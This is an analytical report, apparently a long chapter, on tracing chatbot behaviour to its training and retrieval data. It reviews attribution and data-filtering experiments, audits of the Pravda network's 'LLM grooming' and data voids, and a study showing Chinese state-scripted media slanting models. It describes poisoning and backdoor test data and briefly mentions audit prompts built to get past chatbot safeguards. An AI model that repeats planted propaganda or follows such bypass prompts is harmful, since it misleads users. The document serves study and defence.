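| LESS (gradients), Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| EK-FAC (gradients with approximate *H*), Pythia 1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |

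A simple baseline that checks whether two texts produce similar activity inside the model got the best result in the easier version. But that baseline and the gradient methods did much worse once the data included refusals, because a refusal resembles the toxic request it answers. The performance of the two best classifiers hardly changed. In Eastmere, the same weakness could lead an investigator to flag the council's denial of the rumour along with the rumour.

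Gradient methods did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents, for example changing Microsoft to Google, so that methods could not rely on shared wording to find them. With Pythia 1B, the best gradient method placed 50% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 31% for BM25. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, the best gradient method and the internal-activity baseline were nearly equal, at 62.6% and 62.5%. In earlier tests that left the wording intact, the simple methods had often done better.

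Choosing pretraining data with a classifier that grades how educational a page is gave slightly better results than using a gradient method that needed about ten times as much computation.

No method performed best on every task, so the choice of method can determine who is blamed. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Investigators can guard against this by naming their method before they see its results, and by reporting the other methods' results as well.

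### Thousands of similar documents

Tracing works best when the cause is a distinct group of documents. In 2022 Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues published *Poison Forensics*, a method for image classifiers and malware detectors. It started from one known failure, grouped training examples by their effect on the model, and discarded the groups that the attack did not need. The method worked well on planted data, but it assumed that there had been an attack.

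Researchers still test tracing methods for language models on planted data, because nobody knows the true causes of behaviour in a real corpus. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), for example, uses harmful examples, backdoors and false knowledge. Rosser and Lee found in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) that a method that passes such a test may still fail on ordinary behaviour.

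They first tested the methods on a case where they knew which examples caused the misbehaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more widely, with 6,000 harmless chats. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

| How the removed examples were chosen | Risky examples among them | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
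| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC (gradients) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Internal activity, with a trained classifier | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Another language model read the text | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The gradient method found 71% of the risky examples, but removing them helped little more than removing random examples. Reading the text worked best here because the bad advice was visible.

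Rosser and Lee then tried to remove seven ordinary habits from a version of Olmo 3, such as presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples. Only about 0.2% of these combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing the 10% that each method ranked as most responsible for the habit of validating feelings did not reduce it. For most of the seven habits, targeted removal worked no better than random removal, even when they removed 25% of the examples. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests.

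Training only on coding problems produced most of the same habits. Rosser and Lee think the model had already learned them as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any assistant-like data could bring that character out. They used a small add-on to the model and about 1% of the usual data, so full training might give different results. Still, the experiment shows that the most obvious examples of a behaviour may not be the ones that sustain it.

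Models can also recall facts after sentences that state them are removed from the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence in a Wikipedia corpus that mentioned both halves of certain facts, and many that mentioned only one half. The model's accuracy on facts that the corpus had supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

Adding up individual scores doesn't solve the problem. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores, so it ignores how documents affect one another. If each of the forty Eastmere pages scores low because the others repeat it, the total will be low too.

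### From a document to its author

Even if the investigator establishes that forty pages caused the Eastmere answer, she can't tell from the model who wrote them or why. With an open corpus, she can at least look for the original pages, because OLMoTrace links most pretraining documents to their web addresses.

Archived copies of a page may show when a claim was added. If a copy from March lacks the sentence about lead and one from June has it, somebody added it in between. Investigators should search the raw crawls as well as the training set, since deduplication may have kept only a late copy. The oldest archived copy shows only that the page was published by that date, because a crawler can take months or years to find a page.

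Domain records can show when someone registered an address and sometimes who owns it, although many owners use privacy services. Forty addresses registered on the same afternoon would suggest one operator. An address that the plumber has owned since 2009 would suggest ordinary web text. The registration date can mislead if an old address has a new owner, because a recent page there can look well established.

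Dates are most useful for ruling out explanations, since a page can't have affected training that came before it or been aimed at chatbots that didn't exist yet. But the publication date printed on a page can be false, so it needs to be checked against an archive. Even if all these records point to one contractor, he may have built the forty sites to influence voters rather than chatbots.

### When the training data is closed

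With an open-weight model such as Llama, an outsider can calculate the gradient for any page she suspects. But she has no list of the training documents, so she can't compare that page with the others the model trained on, or confirm that the model trained on it at all. With a model available only through a website or a paid service, she can't calculate gradients either. She can test whether the model reproduces a passage, but only the developer can search the training data for that passage or retrain the model without it.

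The training data summary that the EU requires fills little of this gap. If it gave the date when collection ended, she could exclude anything published later. Its list of the largest sources might include the newspaper that covers Eastmere, but it would almost certainly leave out forty small sites about tap water.

Even a complete list of websites wouldn't show which pages survived filtering, how often training repeated them or whether they changed the model. To check an allegation about particular pages, the developer could instead let an independent auditor search the final training data for them. The auditor could publish the number of copies, the crawl dates and the training stage without releasing the rest of the corpus.

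## The Pravda network in chatbot answers

Outsiders can't search a commercial chatbot's training data for articles from the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram posts. So researchers have mostly studied the network's influence by asking chatbots questions and checking whether the answers repeat its claims or link to its sites. In three such audits from 2025 and 2026, chatbots repeated false or contested Russian claims in 5%, 33% and about 70% of answers.

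### A news network with hardly any readers

The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, first described the network in February 2024. It found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the sites, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

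The term "LLM grooming" comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, a US nonprofit, uses it to mean placing large amounts of text online so that language models become more likely to reproduce a certain view. It found that the Pravda sites served human readers badly. The sites had no search function, pictures overlapped, and scrolling sometimes failed. The site aimed at the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. At least half of the 67 Telegram channels attached to the network had eight subscribers or fewer. The project concluded that the most likely audience was search eng

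 crawlers and the programs that collect text for language models.

Grooming could work through training or retrieval. DFRLab considers training the more serious route, because a developer can block a site from a chatbot's searches but must retrain a model to remove what it has learned. The audits tested finished chatbots, most of which could search the web, so their results mainly concern retrieval.

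The best-known estimate of the network's output, more than 3.6 million articles a year, is rough. The American Sunlight Project extrapolated it from 2,134 articles counted on ten of the network's 97 sites over 48 hours. One Serbian-language site supplied over half of that sample. The project thought the estimate was probably too low, because the US site, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites together. The estimate dates from early 2025 and covers what the network publishes, but NewsGuard then wrote that 3.6 million articles from 2024 were "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems. Nobody has counted how many of the articles affected a chatbot, and Common Crawl held only about 40,000 pages from the English site in November 2025.

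### Three audits

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. One was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. NewsGuard put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

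For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots in April 2025 with 13 questions. Five questions used NewsGuard's claims, three covered broad claims that well-known media had already refuted, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. The researchers put each question to each chatbot eight times, half the time from Manchester and half from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

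The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The Index, a not-for-profit company, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. These sites included Russian state media and covert networks. Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral in 71%.

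| Audit | Questions | What counted as repeating or supporting a claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims in three wordings, one of them malicious | Stating the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, some broad and some obscure | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Passing on the claim, even while doubting it | About 70% |

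### The choice of questions

A third of NewsGuard's answers came from the malicious requests, some of which included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard reported only the overall rate, which is compatible with very different results for ordinary users. About 151 answers repeated a false claim. If all 150 malicious requests produced one, only about one of the other 300 answers did. If the malicious requests worked no better than the neutral questions, an ordinary user had about a one in three chance of receiving a false answer on these subjects.

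The wording of the questions may also explain some of the gap between the first two audits. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact, often with links to Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers they received cited a Pravda site. But they ran their test about seven weeks later, after NewsGuard had published a report explaining that the story was false and other media had covered it. The first audit could therefore have improved the results of the second by adding to the reliable text the chatbots could draw on.

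The Index deliberately chose subjects on which chatbots were likely to fail. One question asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russia's defence ministry had announced this in July 2026, and the Index found no mainstream report of it. Its 70% failure rate applies to questions of that kind and doesn't measure how often people encounter such claims in ordinary use.

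In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) came closer to measuring ordinary use. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the Kremlin's account, and the rate was even lower for the news-based questions.

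They think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. But size alone can't explain the Index's result, because a true rate of 10% would rarely produce 70% in 128 answers by chance, even allowing for repeated questions. The Index also sampled a different population of questions. Suppose that 1% of people's questions about Ukraine concern data voids, and that a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70% of its answers to those and 2% of its answers to the rest. The Index would report 70%, a survey of ordinary questions would report about 2.7%, and both figures would be correct.

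### The rules for scoring an answer

When asked about Volnoye for the Index, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. That is a reasonable answer to a question about a disputed village, but the Index counts it as repeating the claim. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Claude's headline figure could therefore be 70%, counting every answer that repeated a claim, or about 20%, counting only those that presented it as true.

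NewsGuard's scoring rule lies between those of the other two audits. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeats a claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues looked for answers that confirmed the claim. The appendix section *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim. Ten described conflicting reports, and another ten called the claim unverified. If all twenty had counted as failures, the failure rate would have risen from 5% to about 10%. The scoring rule matters, but it probably doesn't explain all of the difference from NewsGuard's 33%.

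Even one organisation's figures can be hard to compare. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24% on Pravda claims that May, counting answers that neither repeated nor refuted the claim. The March figure of 33% leaves those answers out, and would have been 52% with them included. The improvement may therefore have been much larger than the fall from 33% to 24%, unless the May claims were easier.

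Chatbots also give different answers to the same question. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian takeover to stating the takeover as settled fact. Auditors who asked only once could have recorded either answer.

### Repeating a claim without citing the network

None of the headline figures measures how often the Pravda network caused a false answer. The network's sites copy stories that are also available elsewhere, so a chatbot can repeat one without having used a Pravda page. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, and some of those answers refuted the stories. At least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers therefore contained no such link, though two of the ten chatbots never cite sources.

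Citing Pravda sites and giving false answers are more clearly separate in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash never cited a Pravda site, but it supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the study's 21 false answers. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 Pravda citations but gave far fewer false answers. Ranking these chatbots by how often they linked to the network would therefore not identify the one that gave false answers most often.

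Gemini could have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or taken them from the questions. Two Gemini answers to the same question disagreed about the false claim 17% of the time, compared with 3 to 4% for the other chatbots, which suggests that guessing played a part. Alyukov and colleagues did not test for hallucination, but they considered it unlikely as a general explanation because they saw no invented web addresses and several chatbots gave the same false answers.

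### The data-void argument

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids, the kind of gap in reliable coverage that Google blamed for its advice to eat rocks, explain the Pravda citations better than grooming does. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. When a chatbot searches for a subject that reliable sources have barely covered, it uses whatever it finds.
2. If the network had successfully groomed chatbots, they would cite it in answers to many kinds of question.
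3. In the test, they cited it almost entirely in answers about narrow claims that closely matched Pravda stories.
4. Gaps in reliable coverage are therefore the better explanation.

The first step is widely accepted, even at NewsGuard. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, Crovitz, the company's co-chief executive, writes that bad sources are often the only news a model can reach. One reason is that a chatbot may be unable to read the reliable reporting that exists. According to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, leading newspapers usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free. A subject can therefore be a data void for a chatbot even when newspapers have covered it.

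The 34 citations are weaker evidence for the third step than their number suggests, because they come from only five pairings of a chatbot with a question, and most are repetitions. Copilot cited Pravda all eight times for each of three questions and four times for a fourth, and Grok-2 cited it six times for a fifth. None of the three broad questions produced a citation, but neither did five of the ten narrow ones. If the five questions that produced citations had been picked at random from the 13, all three broad ones would have been left out about 20% of the time. The pattern fits the data-void explanation, but it could easily be chance.

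The second step is the weakest, because a campaign can use voids, topics that few other sources cover. Its operators have little hope of outranking every major newspaper on whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine, but a claim about secret laboratories in Armenia faces much less competition. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how a story can spread through fringe sites until AI systems that summarise those pages reinforce it.

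A campaign can also create the void by inventing an event, because no reliable source will have written about something that didn't happen. In 2026 a BBC reporter tested this by publishing a page about a made-up hot-dog-eating contest, and chatbots repeated it as fact. His purpose is known only because he explained it. A developer who found the page without that explanation might have taken it for a joke, like the one about glue on pizza.

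The contractor in Eastmere is in the same position as the reporter. The council has no reason to deny his story about lead before he publishes it. His page may be the only one on the subject for a while, and a chatbot that cites it then will be responding to a data void, exactly as we would expect from the argument.

Alyukov and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that voids can be artificial, but point out that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it. If the operators were exploiting voids, they would presumably concentrate on obscure subjects. This is a fair argument against careful targeting, but a weaker one against a cheap campaign that publishes everything and expects some of it to cover subjects nobody else has written about. An automated network saves very little by leaving out the other stories.

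### How much the niche citations should count

An example with invented probabilities shows how much depends on the second step. Let *E* be the finding that chatbots cite the network only on niche questions. Let *V* be the explanation that voids produced the citations without anyone aiming at AI systems, and *G* the explanation that grooming did. The finding changes the odds between them according to

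odds of *G* after *E* = odds of *G* before *E* × P(*E* | *G*) / P(*E* | *V*).

Suppose *V* would produce the finding 90% of the time. *G* might produce it only 10% of the time if successful grooming would normally show up on all topics, but 70% of the time if grooming works through voids. The last column assumes that the researcher considered *G* and *V* equally likely beforehand.

| Version of grooming | P(*E* \| *G*) | P(*E* \| *G*) / P(*E* \| *V*) | Probability of grooming afterwards |
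|---|---|---|---|
| Shows up on all topics | 0.1 | 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 | 10% |
| Works through voids | 0.7 | 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 | 44% |

The finding is strong evidence against grooming in the first row but barely changes the researcher's opinion in the second. A researcher who thinks the two versions of grooming are equally likely would use the average, 0.4, and finish at 31%.

The disagreement between the two rows is about how a campaign would work, so more citations of the same kind wouldn't settle it. Evidence of the operators' intent, such as a list of subjects they chose because nobody else had covered them, would help more.

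### The same questions in Latvian, Russian and English

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, complicates both explanations. The researchers collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election of October 2026 from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews. The Estonian blog Propastop gives further details in *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026). The researchers asked 54 questions in three languages over ten weeks, before and after the vote, and recorded whether each answer cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced.

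| Language of the question | Answers citing a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Answers citing a source owned by one |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The wider category depends on judgement. The most frequently cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers assessed as following Kremlin narratives. Excluding bb.lv would lower the totals, but the difference between languages doesn't depend on such cases. The Russian rate is nearly thirteen times the Latvian rate by the stricter measure and about nine times by the wider one. For 52 of the 54 questions, answers in Russian used hostile sources more often than answers in Latvian did.

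The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations. The assistants relied much more on Russia's foreign ministry, the state news outlet Sputnik and other institutions that operate openly. If somebody built the network to get into chatbots' answers, it did far worse here than media the Russian state publishes under its own name. The network may still have helped spread stories that chatbots cited from other sources, but the citation counts provide no evidence of that.

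Hostile citations also did not increase before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve pages rather than from coordinated interference. The lack of an increase counts against a last-minute campaign, but a permanent effort would look the same before and after a vote, and Propastop points to decades of Russian work to influence Russian speakers abroad. The assistants also changed during the study. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, which could have hidden an increase in what those outlets published.

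Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects such as history, language policy and minority rights, which is a problem for the data-void argument. When the question was whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, as many as 80% of answers cited a hostile source. Claude used Russia's Central Election Commission as a source to explain Latvia's electoral system, although Latvian official sources also describe it.

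The data void may be in Russian, with pro-Kremlin outlets dominating in that language even if there is plenty of good material on Latvian history in Latvian and English. That probably explains part of the result, but the assistants differed too much for it to explain everything. Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers, while OpenAI's search service did so in 16.8%, although both could search the same web. Unless OpenAI's service cited fewer pages, it must have found other sources for many of the same questions.

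In 13,476 answers about the 2026 Swedish election, hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of those in Russian and 0.1% of those in Swedish. The rates for Arabic and Somali were also below 1%, so using a minority language was not enough to produce the effect. Russia's large state media industry writes in Russian about its neighbours, and presumably no hostile state publishes nearly as much about Sweden in Somali.

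Smaller studies also find that using Russian makes a difference. In Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, a set of audits from September 2026, Russian state or state-linked media were among the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found Russian state sources in almost a fifth of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine. According to Ridl, a website on Russian politics, language had only a marginal effect in that study, but the topic mattered a great deal. However, ISD asked its questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, so it could not have detected an effect of Russian.

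This may also be why Gemini's results differ so much between two of the studies. Gemini had the highest rate of hostile citations in the Russian answers about Latvia, but Greene and Shapiro found that it cited no Kremlin domains. The studies also covered different subjects and defined hostile sources differently, so a company could truthfully advertise one result while a critic quoted the other.

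An answer that cites a hostile source is not necessarily wrong. In the Latvian study, most answers to checkable factual questions were accurate. The bigger failing was that the chatbots rarely told readers when a source was hostile state media. Only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used of these outlets identified them as such.

### Blocking the sites

If Kremlin-aligned pages cause chatbots to agree with Kremlin claims, removing the pages should reduce the agreement. The Global Disinformation Index tried this with Claude. It compared 34 matched pairs of answers, each with one answer that used ordinary search and one that used search with a list of 191 sites excluded. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers with ordinary search, but for only one when they were excluded.

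The effect on the answers themselves was unclear. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, and the Index says these numbers are too small to show a difference. They are consistent with a real change of ten percentage points in either direction. The test can't rule out that the sites made a difference, but it doesn't support the idea that blocking them fixes the problem.

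Agreement might persist because the claim appears on a site that is not on the list, or because the question suggests it. Older claims could also come from training, but the Volnoye claim very probably did not, since the models were answering in August 2026 about an announcement from July. The Index could separate these explanations by asking the same questions with search switched off, and again in neutral wording with the list in place.

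The network's claims are especially hard to trace when they are copied onto respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Almost four-fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. A chatbot that took a claim from one of those pages would cite Wikipedia, so checking its citations against a list of Pravda addresses would not catch the claim. The editor who added the link may have sincerely mistaken the site for a news outlet.

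DFRLab is right that a developer can quickly block a site from a chatbot's searches. This stops the chatbot from citing the site, but the developer has to check the answers again to find out whether it also stops the chatbot from repeating the false claim.

### What the operators wanted

An audit of chatbot answers cannot establish why the Pravda network exists. A chatbot might cite the network constantly even if its operators had never thought about AI, or never cite it even if influencing AI was their only aim.

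The network publishes thousands of articles a day for almost no readers. This is some evidence for the American Sunlight Project's explanation, because grooming chatbots doesn't require human readers. The project also considered two other motives, which could operate alongside grooming. The network might be saturating the web so that people come across its stories somewhere, or repeating them in several places because people tend to believe what they have heard before. The sites' poor design and clumsy translation could also be signs of a contractor paid by the article. Viginum found that the network used search engine optimisation, but publishers did that long before chatbots existed.

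It is also uncertain when the network began. The project argues that it started in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, which would fit an operation aimed at language models. But a footnote in the same report dates its founding to early 2022, and NewsGuard gives April 2022. If either earlier date is right, the network is older than ChatGPT, and its operators could have made AI a target only later.

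Other organisations have expressed more confidence than this evidence supports. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project wrote that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. The next month NewsGuard said it had "confirmed" a deliberate strategy to infiltrate chatbots, though its new evidence was an audit of the chatbots' answers. By April 2026 DFRLab considered the network "almost certainly intended" to affect certain models.

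The most explicit statement of such an aim comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. At a round table there in January 2025, Dougan said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He also complained that existing models were poor at amplifying Russian news because their developers had trained them on Western media. These remarks are good evidence of what Dougan wanted, but he is known for his own fake local news sites, and NewsGuard does not show that he runs the Pravda network or speaks for TigerWeb.

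The leaked "Project 2026" files that Baker and Bengani described for Bloomberg in June 2026 are stronger evidence than a public boast because they are internal plans. If genuine, the Social Design Agency's plans for sites that would influence chatbots make it more plausible that other Russian operators have the same idea, but they don't concern TigerWeb's websites.

A plan also does not prove that anything worked. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so a contractor's promise to change what chatbots say may be partly a sales pitch. To test that promise, an investigator would have to find out whether the planned sites went online, whether search engines or training crawlers collected them, and whether chatbots' answers on the chosen subjects changed afterwards.

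## Chinese state media in training data

Researchers disagree about why the Pravda network exists, but the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department clearly issues scripts to persuade newspaper readers. Newspapers across China print these scripts, and sometimes dozens run the same one on the same day. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026) that this material has also made American chatbots more favourable to the Chinese government, especially when people question them in Chinese.

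The paper contains six studies, and its authors accept that none is decisive alone. Two search training data for the party's wording, one trains a model on that wording, and three compare models' answers in different languages.

### Matching scripts to web pages

The team began with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. They call both sets state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or curated.

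They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus of nearly 190 million Chinese documents, cleaned and deduplicated from Common Crawl data. For each pair of documents they compared the five-word sequences. If no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity score is

similarity = *s* / √(*mn*),

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and *s* is the number they share. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. The threshold is low because a web page often holds much besides the article. If a script with 100 sequences appears in full on a page with 2,500, the score is 100/√250,000, or exactly 0.2.

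The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3.3% and 24%, depending on the term. Among those about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Material that makes up a small share of a corpus can therefore make up a large share of the training text on one subject.

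Waight and colleagues report 41 times as many matches for state-coordinated media as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That ratio overstates the difference, because it counts copies of state media anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text only at its original address. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, state-coordinated media still had about 12 times as many matches.

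Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. A developer who blocked every known government and news domain would still have kept about 88% of the matched documents.

A page can match without being a propaganda article. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either of one text from the other or of both from a common source, and the other put the figure at 95%. But most matched pages shared only some passages with a script, and many were a jumble of different items. The team thinks the pages match mainly because standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. An essay that quoted a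 speech at length to attack it could also match.

This study found that the party's wording remains in a public corpus after cleaning, but it can't establish that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on the same pages.

### Completing the party's sentences

The team used a memorisation test to find out whether commercial models had seen such text. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated media, and another 1,000 characteristic of the rest of the Chinese web. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. A continuation counted as a match if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would make it identical to the real ending.

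The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. With a stricter limit of 20%, about half as many state phrases counted as completed.

To check whether the state phrases were simply easy to guess, the team looked up each phrase's opening in a sample of 9.5 million web documents and measured how much its endings varied. Every occurrence ended the same way for 44% of the ordinary phrases, but for only 6.5% of the state phrases. The ordinary phrases included many legal disclaimers, which websites copy word for word. The state phrases were harder to predict from general Chinese text, yet the models did at least as well on them.

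The 1,000 phrases are not all separate tests, because two of the published examples are the same sentence about Xi Jinping's thought, shifted by one word. A model that can complete a slogan could also have learned it from any of the sites that repeat it.

The team therefore also tried random three-sentence passages from 6,499 articles, each printed by at least 30 newspapers on the same day. The models reproduced 37 different passages, or about 0.6%, in 50 successful completions. At least four of those completions are weak evidence, because the article's first sentence repeated its opening photo caption, so the prompt already contained the answer. Others are much better evidence. For example, three models continued a 2015 report on an interest-rate cut with the correct new rates for loans and deposits, neither of which was in the prompt, though they could have learned the figures from any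 financial newspaper.

Based on the test, these companies' training data very likely contained state-coordinated wording. The test did not measure whether that wording changed the models' opinions.

### Training a model on three kinds of Chinese text

The ideal experiment would train a commercial model again without the state media. As nobody outside the companies can do that, Waight and colleagues added state media to a model that had seen very little of it. They chose Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose training data contained few Chinese words, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections:

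- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed

Every version then went through the same instruction tuning, mostly in English. The team asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a model trained without the extra Chinese text. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

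If the experiment had used only the scripted articles, a higher score would have been hard to interpret. Any Chinese text might have made the model more favourable, perhaps because people writing in Chinese tend to think well of China, or because the extra training disturbed what the model knew. Comparing the three collections separates these possibilities.

| Comparison | Main difference between the two |
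|---|---|
| Web pages and no extra training | More Chinese text of any kind |
| Other controlled news and web pages | News from newspapers under state control |
| Scripted news and other controlled news | Whether the government supplied the script |

All three collections made the model more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. But scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted news examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

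When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on other controlled news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripts called China a democracy. The pattern was less clear when the models were asked whether local elections are fair. All four answered yes, at least in part. The one trained on web pages wrongly added that China has a multi-party system, and the one trained on controlled news gave the most critical answer.

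This is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, because the researchers chose the text used to train each model and kept the later training the same. However, scripted and other news were matched on topics as broad as "local politics", so the scripts may have dealt more often with party leaders or the political system. That difference in subject matter, rather than government authorship, could explain some of the gap between the effects of scripted and other news.

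The conditions also favoured a large effect. Waight and colleagues trained the model on the new text just before testing it, and they note that recent examples probably influence a model more than early ones. They also did not dilute the scripts with other documents, and dilution had greatly reduced the damage in the "brain rot" experiment. The slant also weakened when the team translated the instruction-tuning data into Chinese, which suggests that commercial post-training could remove some of it. However, the main result held with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and when GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing two.

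The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese. English answers changed less. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, their answers should also be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The team registered their plan in advance, then tested this prediction on GPT-3.5. They asked it questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader or whether China's legislature is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing the original language of either.

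For the 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. The team then used models as judges for a larger set of questions and more chatbots.

| Model answering | Judge | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Nine people | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | 68.8% |
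| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Waight and colleagues note that the larger model from each company has the bigger gap. But the larger model also judged its own answers, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from size and how much from the judge.

For 191 control questions about other countries, the assistants chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would give. But this average combines questions on which most assistants preferred the Chinese answer with others on which most preferred the English one. The controls included questions about Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un as well as American presidents. In the larger test, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference for Britain or the United States. The controls therefore rule out a general tendency to be more favourable in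 Chinese, but they don't rule out language effects outside Chinese politics.

A retrieval system can also make a model's answers differ between languages, as in the Latvian election study, but GPT-3.5 had no built-in web search when the team questioned it in November 2023.

Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask, so the team repeated the test with 822 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts and questions mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Every model again favoured China more in Chinese.

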